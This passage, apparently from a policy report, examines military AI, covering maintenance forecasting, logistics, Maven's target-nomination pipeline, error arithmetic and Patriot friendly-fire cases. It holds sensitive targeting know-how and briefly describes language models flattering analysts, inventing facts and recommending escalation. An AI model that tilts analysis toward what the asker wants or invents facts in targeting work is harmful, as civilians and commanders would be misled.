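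Overall readiness remains poor. *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that 25 of 27 Army and Air Force aircraft types missed their fiscal year 2024 goals for the share of time they could fly and perform at least one mission. Nineteen missed by more than ten percentage points. These results show how much besides prediction limits readiness, including old aircraft, missing parts and too few trained mechanics. The services have used prediction too little for the results to be evidence that it fails.

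Better forecasts can temporarily worsen a parts shortage. A unit that waits for a breakdown has a broken part to send for overhaul when it requests a new one. Acting on a forecast means requesting the new part before the old one is available for overhaul, so the supply system needs more spares in circulation. When GAO auditors visited, the Air Force had no additional spares to support predictive maintenance on its KC-135 refuelling aircraft.

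### PANDA's results

PANDA is the Air Force's main attempt to move beyond pilot projects. Hardin reports in *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* that the service has made it the "system of record" for predictive maintenance, meaning the official source for this information. Its first sensor models covered the B-1B bomber. C3 AI says that work began in September 2022 and the models were in use within 16 weeks. The C-5 followed in January 2023.

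The company reports that 29 models cover 11 kinds of failure on the B-1B, and that PANDA has detected hundreds of failures. It also claims 92 percent "accuracy of alerts scored" and says the time between extracting aircraft data and analysing an alert has fallen by up to 85 percent.

These are a supplier's figures for its own product. The 92 percent covers only alerts that were scored, so its usefulness depends on how many were left out and how the scored ones were chosen. If engineers scored the 100 clearest alerts out of 400, the result would reveal little about the other 300. The figure also excludes failures that produced no alert, which pilots most need to know about. The 85 percent applies only to analysis. If an aircraft waits six weeks for a spare part, cutting the analysis from a day to an hour barely reduces its time out of service.

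The Air Force also makes broad claims. AFLCMC says this approach "eliminates unplanned operational disruptions" caused by breakdowns and aborted missions. No maintenance method can eliminate them for an aircraft with thousands of parts, most of which have no predictive model. An official measure of PANDA's effect would be better evidence than either set of claims, but GAO's recommendation that the Air Force plan such measures was still open in January 2026.

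Air Force officials sounded more cautious that summer, describing most of the service's AI work on maintenance and supply as experimentation or market research in DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*. Prediction software was already helping to maintain engines for the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and officials planned to bring AI maintenance tools to the B-52 bomber within a year. Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who oversees bombers, said that turning decades of old maintenance data into reliable advice was "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice". Brigadier General William Ottati, who oversees transport and refuelling aircraft, wanted suppliers to explain where their data came from and how they would handle errors in it.

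### Planning supply, from DART to Monument

Armies used AI to plan transport long before they had sensors on every engine. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) helped US transport planners move a large force to Saudi Arabia. *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a report by BBN Systems and Technology, which worked on the tool, confirms that an early version supported the deployment and the 1991 war that followed.

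DART tested transport plans but did not write them. Planners already had a list of every unit to be moved, its means of transport, and its departure and arrival dates. Skidmore explains in *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2* that DART ran this list through standard simulations and highlighted people or cargo that would arrive late. Planners then revised the list and tested it again. Skidmore, who worked at the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, said that no system that generated plans was in operational use anywhere in the military, partly because officers wanted to remain in charge.

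DART is known mainly for the money it supposedly saved, and there are two versions of the claim. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites a 1994 US Commerce Department report as saying that DART repaid everything the US government had invested in AI over 30 years. Hedberg (2002) reports that Victor Reis, director of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, said DART repaid DARPA's own 30 years of AI investment within a few months.

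The versions differ on whose spending DART repaid. Tate gives no calculation, and Reis led the agency that had paid for the research. Checking either version would require the total cost of the research, the cost of the deployment, and an estimate of what the same deployment would have cost without DART. Because the deployment without DART never happened, the result would depend heavily on how its cost was estimated. The savings claim remains unverified, although there is good evidence that DART was used in a real war.

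AI tools now help the U.S. military buy supplies as well as move them. The services get spare parts through a system they share with the Defense Logistics Agency, which stores and distributes supplies for all of them. Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official responsible for keeping equipment ready, described the newer software at a panel in May 2026. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports that one tool, Monument, identifies what is reducing readiness and estimates how much a particular purchase would improve it. The Pentagon is developing a second AI tool to find suppliers for the parts. Kelleher also wants the services, the agency and the Pentagon to work from a single readiness plan.

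Kelleher gave examples of what Monument can calculate, but no results. The Pentagon could test the tool fairly easily. Before buying a batch of valves, it could record Monument's forecast that they will raise a fleet's availability by, say, four percentage points within six months, then compare that with what happens. Repeating this would show how reliable the forecasts are. The Pentagon also has too few skilled workers to do the planned repairs. Kelleher saw no short-term fix, because new recruits need training and can't easily replace a welder with 40 years' experience.

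### Delivery without a driver

Delivery is the most dangerous part of supply near the front. Ukrainian units use ground robots, small wheeled or tracked vehicles, to carry ammunition, food and water to forward positions and to bring back wounded soldiers. A person usually steers the robot by remote control and still makes the decisions, but avoids the danger of the road. In 2011, the US Marine Corps began using uncrewed K-MAX helicopters to fly cargo to outposts in Afghanistan. One crashed in 2013 without hurting anyone.

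Robots need more autonomy when the enemy jams the radio link. A robot that loses contact can stop, go back or continue along its planned route. The enemy may destroy or capture it if it stops, but nobody can correct it if it continues and a shell has blocked the road or a family is walking along it. Engineers can restrict it to a mapped track, keep its speed low, make it halt for any person, and program it to return after two minutes without contact. These limits suit a delivery robot better than a weapon because a delivery robot can usually stop safely when the situation is unclear. Stopping delays the ammunition, which can matter a great deal, but it doesn't cause a mistaken attack.

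The number of trips completed is a poor measure of success because it can rise when fighting intensifies or when each robot carries less. A fair comparison would count trips started, loads delivered, vehicles lost and people hurt, both for robots and for crewed vehicles on similar routes.

Robots that carry wounded soldiers need stricter limits than robots that carry supplies. If a robot carrying water breaks down, the unit can send another, but a casualty may die during the wait. A commander might therefore use a robot that fails on one trip in ten to carry water, but use it for casualties only when every other way of moving them is more dangerous. Heavy driverless trucks on public roads are another exception to the general pattern of risk in logistics, because they may hit civilians who never agreed to be put in danger.

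### How far the case for logistics holds

People have good reasons to consider logistics a safer use of AI than targeting. Without unusual discipline, supply officers soon see whether a forecast was right, can often reverse a mistake, and usually have time to check an order. If an air force tests a bad forecasting program in peacetime, it mainly loses money.

The advantages weaken when users can't check the software. Maurer reports that units deployed with the F-35 fighter lack some of the data they need to make certain repairs themselves. Several Pentagon programmes have come to depend on one supplier because they did not obtain the rights to technical data early enough. If software predicts that an F-35 pump is about to fail and only the manufacturer knows the pump's design limits, the mechanic can't judge the warning independently. The air force then has to trust the supplier or ground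 the jet. It can avoid this by securing the necessary data before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

An enemy can also exploit supply data. False stock records could send ammunition to the wrong depot, and the error might go unnoticed until troops needed the ammunition. Stolen maintenance forecasts could reveal which aircraft will be out of service next week. Physical stock counts and limits on automatic orders can contain some of this damage. For instance, the software might need an officer's approval before it changes any delivery by more than 20 percent. Staff also have to practise working with missing data. Maurer says that US Indo-Pacific Command and the services had not ensured that their exercises and war games set objectives for maintenance and repair. A forecasting system that works at an American base may therefore be untested for wartime use, when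 its users would need it most.

Aircraft safety shows that warnings alone do not prevent accidents. The Air Force's rate of serious accidents with the Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, rose from an average of about 51 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2015 to 2022 to about 89 in the following two years. Maurer identified too few maintenance staff and weak oversight of risks the Pentagon already knew about. Units in different services also did not receive all of one another's hazard and accident reports. She does not blame predictive software. But units that struggle to act on known hazards will have the same trouble with predicted ones, and extra alerts could distract mechanics from more urgent work.

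Deciding who gets scarce supplies first is harder to treat as a forecasting problem. Suppose two artillery units need shells, only one truck is available, and the farther unit is covering a retreat. A program set to deliver the most shells may choose the nearer unit, while one set to minimise its own side's deaths may choose the farther one. Both answers can be mathematically correct. Skidmore saw an early form of this difficulty in 1990s planning software, which treated every requirement as absolute and could not relax the least important ones when they conflicted. She wanted the software to handle priorities, but people would still have to decide what those priorities were.

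Evacuation requires deciding which wounded people to help first. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded, including enemies, receive treatment. A program that ranked patients by how soon they could fight again would break that rule even if its predictions were accurate. The order in which helicopters collect the wounded can decide who reaches a surgeon in time, so medical staff should set that order and be able to change it.

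Software can still help with these choices by showing which unit will run out of shells first or how long each flight will take. A named commander or doctor should then set the priorities and record the reasons. If the same platform handles both supply and strikes, that record also helps keep anyone from using a delivery ranking to rank targets.

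## Software that recommends targets: how it works, how fast and how accurate

The best-known platform for planning American strikes is the Maven Smart System. Palantir built it for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with the much smaller job of finding objects in drone video. Much of what the public knows about both comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed hundreds of people for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises the book but says the project's leaders may sometimes have given her a curated view. The Pentagon keeps the budget secret, and many published performance figures come from officials or suppliers with a stake in the project's success.

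### From drone video to a targeting platform

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Analysts searched it frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment (Al-Monitor, 2026). Satellites made the backlog worse. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

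Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer at the Pentagon, wanted software to make the first pass. According to Kraus, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The program put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved Project Maven in April 2017.

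The first users of Project Maven's software, special operations troops in Somalia, soon disconnected it. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson explained that the software examined each still frame separately and found an object in some frames but not in others, so its markers flickered on and off. It also marked everything it recognised, including things the troops didn't care about. The project then sent someone to work beside the analysts and adjust the display. During one live raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen, and some sceptics began to change their minds. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage.

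Google, an early partner, did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Cukor turned to Palantir for a single map that would show intelligence from every source and let an operator act on it. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020, and from 2022 used it to help Ukraine find Russian equipment. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense decided to make the platform a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget.

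The range of tasks the software was allowed to do expanded greatly in those nine years. Pentagon officials first presented Maven as an aid to intelligence analysts. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a magazine review of Manson's book, the aim was always to speed up the kill chain. Work told Manson that he had been pursuing autonomy all along, including software that would find targets and match them with weapons. Limiting the software's tasks gives outsiders little assurance if the people who set the limit already plan to exceed it.

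The name "Maven" now covers several things, which confuses arguments about how well it works. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) distinguishes NGA Maven, the image-analysis software of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), from the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence. Published accuracy figures mostly concern the image software. Speed figures usually describe the whole platform and the people using it, so combining them with the accuracy figures as if they came from one test would be misleading.

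### From data feed to approved strike

Suppose the attacking force is still looking for the ammunition depot by the railway siding. The work begins with data feeds. In 2024 the version of the platform at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 of them. They can include drone video, satellite photographs, radar, intercepted signals, social media posts and reports on the readiness of friendly units. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Cukor said his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. His figures are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that much of the time saved comes from putting all the data on one screen.

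Object detection comes next. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* identifies the method as a convolutional neural network, a program that scans an image with many small filters. Early filters respond to edges and corners, and later ones combine these into larger patterns such as wheels or a gun barrel. The program draws a box around a likely object, labels it and gives it a score. Engineers train it on hand-labelled pictures, and a single algorithm may need 10,000 of them. Someone must choose the minimum score at which a box appears on screen. A lower minimum finds more trucks but produces more false alarms. An analyst can then confirm or reject the label.

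Fusion combines the detections with the other information on the map. If a satellite image shows six trucks at the siding at 10:40 and an antenna picks up a military radio there at 10:42, software can link the two records because their locations and times nearly match. Together they are better evidence than either alone. But if the antenna's position estimate is off by 200 metres, the radio may have been in an army car passing the bakery.

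Staff must do more work before a detection becomes a target nomination. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, described in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), staff of the 18th Airborne Corps identified possible targets, determined their locations, kept only the lawful and valid ones, and ranked those by priority. Image software helps most with the first two tasks. Even if it correctly labels an object as a truck, staff can't tell from the label whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

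Mistakes about location are dangerous because they can pass through every later stage unnoticed. Manson describes how American troops in Afghanistan called in a strike in 2001, and then the battery in their targeting device ran out. When the device restarted, it replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. This happened long before Maven, but a faster system would also pass on such an error more quickly.

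The platform's software then proposes weapons for the target, ranking the available aircraft and other options by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A ranking on those three factors alone would favour the nearest aircraft even if its bomb was too large for the target's surroundings. Planners therefore need to know which factors the software used before they accept its first choice.

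The request then goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, users watch the result and store the damage assessment in the same platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this work used to require eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

The person who approves the strike may depend heavily on what earlier users accepted. When Manson visited the platform's developers in 2023 and 2024, their diagram of the decision process showed six points at which a person took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) recounts Manson's conversation with an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later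 found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" without much idea of why the software had flagged each target.

### What language models added

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, to classified networks. Maven then used Claude for its language functions until the Pentagon moved to replace the model in 2026 after a dispute over limits on its use.

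CSIS describes several of these functions, based on unpublished Palantir documents. Users can upload documents and ask questions about them, consult assistants that have access to their organisation's information, and build new tools without writing code. Another function helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. These are mainly office tasks, though some of the offices using the software plan attacks.

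Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, described more ambitious uses to Manson. He said language models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, and help develop possible courses of action. For example, a model might detect that trucks gather at the siding every third night and draft two plans for attacking them. A 2023 Palantir demonstration showed an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield and receiving proposed courses of action, but it illustrated planned functions, not actual military use.

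It is less clear how much the models contribute to choosing targets. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson explains that computer vision finds targets, while language models speed up the steps around that work. Some press accounts of the Iran war go further and credit Maven and Claude together with suggesting and prioritizing targets. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a language model can rank buildings that other software has found. The Pentagon has not published enough detail to show which component did the ranking.

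Drafting and ranking need different checks. An officer can compare a draft summary of one building with the evidence in its file. Checking whether that building belongs third on a list of 300 requires knowing a good deal about the other 299. A ranking can also do harm even if every statement in it is true, because the buildings near the top get attention first and those near the bottom may get none.

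Language models tend to agree with the person asking, so an analyst who asks for evidence that a warehouse holds shells may receive a more one-sided summary than one who asks what the warehouse is used for. Analysts can reduce this risk by asking for evidence both for and against a nomination, though they still have to read the original reports. GZERO Media also lists bias, invented facts and a tendency to recommend escalation among the faults the US military knows about but can't yet adequately fix.

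Palantir says its software can work with models from different companies, which keeps the Pentagon from depending on one supplier. But replacing the model makes testing harder. A new model may summarise or rank the same reports differently, so the old model's test results can't be assumed to apply to it.

### What the speed figures measure

Four figures appear again and again in accounts of Maven. They are easy to confuse because three of them include the number 1,000.

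| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matching a cell that had more than 2,000 | Staff needed for similar performance | Army exercises |
| 1,000 targets a day, rising to 5,000 with language models | Targets the system can process | Manson's reporting |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Targets chosen or dismissed | An Army goal |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran | Central Command's count |

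The staffing comparison comes from Probasco, who interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps and others involved in Maven and attended a development exercise in June 2023. She reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. This is impressive, but the targets and end of an exercise are planned in advance. The comparison also doesn't show that the 20 could do everything the 2,000 did, such as running informants or maintaining files for months. Tech Brew later applied the same ratio to the war in Iran, but nobody has published a staff count for that war that would support it.

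Manson reports that Maven had the capacity to process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS traces the claim of a fivefold gain to one anonymous NGA official in her book, who also credited computer vision with an earlier tenfold gain. If both multipliers apply to the same measure, the starting point was about 100 a day. *Point, click, destroy* describes the 5,000 as targets that America can "identify and hit", which is a much stronger claim than processing them, because hitting targets also requires aircraft, weapons and crews that a language model does not supply.

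The hourly figure is often misquoted. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the NGA, said that Army leaders were trying to use Maven to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Probasco had described the same hope the year before. Sandboxx, however, says the system can already make 1,000 nominations an hour. If a cell of 20 had to meet the goal alone, with each member doing nothing but making separate decisions, each would have 72 seconds per target. A single officer who had to approve everything would have 3.6 seconds.

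The Iran figure counts actual attacks. CSIS calls more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but it doesn't identify an earlier campaign with similar forces for comparison. Manson, however, told Hendrix that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". A large opening attack can draw on target files that staff prepared long before the war. She expects that many targets were moving or newly found, though, and the software could have made more difference for those. A count of targets struck also doesn't show how many were the right ones. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a cruise missile hit the school in Minab on that first day.

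Later totals make it unlikely that Maven's capacity limited the pace of US strikes. Manson reported about 6,000 targets struck after ten days. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House total of more than 13,000 after 38 days. These totals imply that US forces struck roughly 250 targets a day from the eleventh day on, a twentieth of the 5,000 that Maven could supposedly process. They may have had too few aircraft or weapons to go faster, or too few targets worth attacking. In either case, nominating targets faster would not have led to many more strikes.

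Wartime figures from Ukraine show how much the nomination stage produces in practice. The 18th Airborne Corps gave Ukrainian forces what it called "points of interest", usually with a location, an elevation and a time. According to Kraus, with Maven's help it passed on 70 on some days and 267 on its record day, an average of only about 11 an hour. The software and its users have had several years to improve since then, but these figures are better evidence than an Army goal because they come from actual operations.

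Some claims concern the time taken per target rather than the number of targets. Whitworth said that one cell cut the time from detection to attack from hours to minutes during an exercise. Central Command's commander has said that AI reduces some processes from hours or days to seconds. This does not mean that every step is faster, because a search for images may shrink to seconds while the legal review takes as long as before.

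### How often the image software is right

According to Pentagon figures that became public in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad conditions.

These results are out of date. Image-recognition software has improved since 2024, and the Pentagon has continued to retrain its models, but no comparable test of the 2026 system appears to be public. CSIS writes that the system's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically, but gives no error rate. It also writes that users can decide faster "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Supporting that claim would require testing users' decisions as well as the software. Neither the old figures nor general progress in AI can establish how accurate Maven is today.

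Accuracy can depend heavily on the conditions in which the software is used. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings. The first algorithms sent to help Ukraine were not ready for snow or tanks. Engineers gathered new satellite images and retrained the models, sometimes overnight, using the long line of Russian vehicles then heading for Kyiv. Of more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022, the project kept about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

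Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises also noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it, which is a good reason to keep engineers close to users. But errors are easier to find in an exercise, because the organisers know where they put the targets. In a war, the staff may not learn that the software missed a gun until it fires at them, and they may never learn that a truck they bombed on the software's recommendation was carrying bread.

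Supporters can fairly object that comparing Maven with an attentive analyst ignores the footage nobody watches. If analysts have time for only a tenth of the images and find 84 percent of the military objects in them, they find only about 8 percent of all the objects, assuming the objects are spread evenly. Software with a 60 percent detection rate would find about seven times as many if it checked every image. It could therefore be worth using as a first filter even though it is worse than a person at judging any one image.

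The comparison still leaves out false alarms. A program that labels every vehicle a tank will find every tank, but it will wrongly flag every other vehicle too. To judge whether a flagged object is likely to be military, an analyst also needs to know how often the program flags civilian objects and how common military objects are in the area.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In a hypothetical example, software searches a town and its surroundings, which contain 10,000 vehicles and buildings, 100 of them military. The software detects 84 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian ones. The 84 percent is the human analysts' score in the 2024 test, which was higher than the software's. The 5 percent is invented, because the published results include no false-alarm rate.

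| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 | 495 | 579 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 9,405 | 9,421 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 84 of the 579 flags, about 15 percent, are correct. The software wrongly flags a small share of civilian objects, but civilian objects outnumber military ones 99 to 1.

The general formula needs three numbers. Let *b* be the share of objects that are military (the base rate), *d* the share of military objects that the software detects, and *f* the share of civilian objects that it wrongly flags. Then:

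share of flags that are right = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In this example, the share of correct flags depends less on the detection rate than on the false-alarm rate and the proportion of objects that are military. With Maven's own detection rate of 60 percent, the share falls from 15 to 11 percent. Cutting false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent, with the original detection rate, raises it from 15 to 46 percent. If half the objects are military, as might be true in a column of vehicles at the front, 94 percent of the flags are correct even at the original error rates. The same software can therefore be fairly reliable at the front even if most of its flags are wrong in a town behind it.

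In the earlier example of aircraft generators, about 15 percent of the alerts were also correct, and replacing every flagged generator still saved money. A commander can't strike every flagged building, because 495 of the 579 objects on this list are civilian.

Defenders of the software would answer that nobody intends to attack everything on the list. A search tool can be useful even when most of its results are wrong, because examining 579 objects is much less work for an analyst than examining 10,000. This argument holds as long as the analyst really examines them. Accepting every flag would be a very inaccurate way of choosing targets.

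### What a second source adds

Suppose staff now check all 579 flagged objects against intercepted radio signals, and this second source has the same error rates. It confirms 84 percent of the 84 military objects, or about 71. It also wrongly confirms 5 percent of the 495 civilian ones, or about 25. Of the 96 objects that both sources support, 71 are military. Requiring both sources to agree has raised the share of correct flags from 15 to 74 percent.

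About one in four identifications is still wrong, which would be a terrible rate for strikes on buildings in a town. A third source of the same quality would raise the share that are correct to about 98 percent. But requiring more sources to agree also means missing more real targets. One source misses 16 of the 100 military objects, requiring two to agree misses 29, and requiring three misses about 41. A commander whose troops are under fire from the missed guns has a reason to ask for fewer checks.

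This arithmetic works only if the sources are independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely. Suppose both repeat an old report that wrongly lists 495 civilian buildings as military stores. The second source will then confirm all the first source's mistakes. If it also confirms the 84 correct flags, the staff will have two sources for all 579 objects and more confidence in the list, but still only 15 percent of the flags will be right.

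Partial overlap also reduces accuracy. If 100 of the 495 false flags come from a mistake that both sources share, the second source confirms all 100, along with about 20 of the remaining 395. The staff then have 71 correct objects and 120 wrong ones supported by both sources, so only 37 percent are right. That is half the share they would expect if they believed the sources were independent.

The 179 feeds at Central Command therefore can't be counted as 179 independent sources. An informant may call a building a depot, an analyst may copy that description onto a map, and a language model may then cite both the informant's report and the map in its summary. The summary appears to have two sources, but the map only repeats the informant's claim. The analyst who checks a detection may not be independent of the software either. If both rely on the same blurred photograph, both may misidentify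 a covered hay wagon.

Maven could help expose these false agreements. Manson told Hendrix that it tags every piece of data so that people can trace it, which could improve accountability. She also wants the military to disclose how many sources it uses to check each target and how long it spends on each decision. A useful rule would require two separate observations made by different methods, and would hold back any nomination whose sources all lead to the same original report. Software could do much of the tracing in seconds, but a drone crew might need an hour to get a new observation, and at 1,000 decisions an hour there would not be enough crews.

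## Weapons that choose targets within limits of type, place and time

An analyst who doubts a target nomination can hold it until someone has reviewed it again. An autonomous weapon usually attacks without that delay, so its users have to do most of their work beforehand by setting its operating envelope: the type of target it may attack, the area it may search, how long it may search, and how someone can stop it.

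### How the envelope limits mistakes

Suppose a commander sends a small armed drone to find ammunition trucks near the railway siding. If the drone may attack only one distinctive model of truck, fewer civilian vehicles will resemble the target. A small search area reduces the number of vehicles of any kind it encounters, and a short flight leaves less time for conditions on the street to change after the commander has judged the attack lawful. The stop command is there for mistakes the other limits don't prevent. But it needs a radio link, which the enemy may jam, so designers must also decide what the drone does when it loses contact, as they must with delivery robots.

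A simple formula shows how the area affects the risk:

expected wrong engagements = civilian vehicles per square kilometre × area searched × chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for the target

In an invented example, the countryside has 0.2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the software mistakes one in ten of them for an ammunition truck. If the drone searches 25 square kilometres per flight, it passes about five civilian vehicles and wrongly engages one every two flights on average. If it searches only one square kilometre with the same software, it wrongly engages one every 50 flights. To match that rate over 25 square kilometres, engineers would have to cut the software's error rate from 10 percent to 0.4 percent.

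The formula treats the vehicles as parked, but when vehicles are moving, the duration of the search can matter as much as its area. If a road through that one square kilometre carries 30 civilian vehicles an hour and the drone circles for 20 minutes, ten vehicles pass beneath it, and the expected number of misidentifications rises from 0.02 to about 1. A drone with one warhead can attack only once, but it has about a 65 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle unless it finds a real ammunition truck first.

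An average density also does not show that civilian vehicles gather on roads and in towns. Identical delivery vans may all fool the software in the same way. The formula counts an attack on an empty van and an attack on a full bus as one error each. It leaves out bystanders near a real ammunition truck and anyone hurt if the drone crashes on the way. It also covers only one flight, so a force that launches 300 drones, each with an expected 0.02 wrong engagements, should expect six. A commander can use the formula to compare two envelopes, but not to predict casualties.

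### Defending ships and bases

Three American air-defence systems have long been able to select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out. They are the Phalanx ship gun, the Aegis system, which connects a warship's radar to its missiles, and the Army's Patriot missile system.

The situations in which these weapons are used set many of their limits. Phalanx covers only about a mile around a ship, an incoming missile crosses that distance in seconds, and few civilian objects fly at the same speed and angle. The case for automation is also good. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, argues that operators who insisted on controlling each engagement could not cope with a mass attack by ballistic missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for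 more than 35 years and is otherwise one of its sharper critics.

The targets are mostly objects, but aircraft carrying people use the same airspace. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines three airliners that air-defence crews shot down, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane and killed all 290 people aboard.

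Even a working stop command may be given too late. On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. The Navy's investigation, described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, found that the ship had mistaken the jet for one of the anti-ship missiles that Houthi forces in Yemen were firing. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both crew members ejected safely, according to the official statement in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

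### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode

A Patriot battery uses radar to detect and identify objects, and a computer station to manage the launch. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, says the system has automated operations with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. That wording blurs the difference between the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, which has a human in the loop, and its automatic mode, which has a human only on the loop.

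Hawley explains that engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little else flies there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. The Patriot works lower, among aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in the 1980s, official guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode.

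That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because the engagements were too fast for people to manage by hand. The Army considered the results a triumph. It then continued to rely on the automatic mode while giving crews less training and staffing them with less experienced people. Hawley warned about the dangers of this kind of automation in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect.

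In the same war, crews ran a Patriot battery past a time limit. *Machine Failing* (2024), which traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software, describes a timing error that made the Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. The battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already written a correction but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long. An operating envelope has to cover the machine's own condition as well as its surroundings, and users have to know those limits.

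### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their radar display indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

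In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many models available worldwide. A Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot had attacked the intended type of target, but in practice "type" meant a flight pattern that friendly aircraft could also fly.

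Both sides of the identification check also had faults. The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send an encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the missile launched itself.

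Planners had not considered the Patriots' positions when they wrote the procedures for aircraft returning to the base, and nobody had kept friendly aircraft out of the area where the Patriots might fire.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the board, and if it had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time available at less than ten seconds. The two figures may refer to different stages of the engagement. If the board's figure is right, the crew had time to check again, but the Army had trained it to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had followed its rules of engagement, which the board listed among the causes.

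### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the first loss, commanders told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again.

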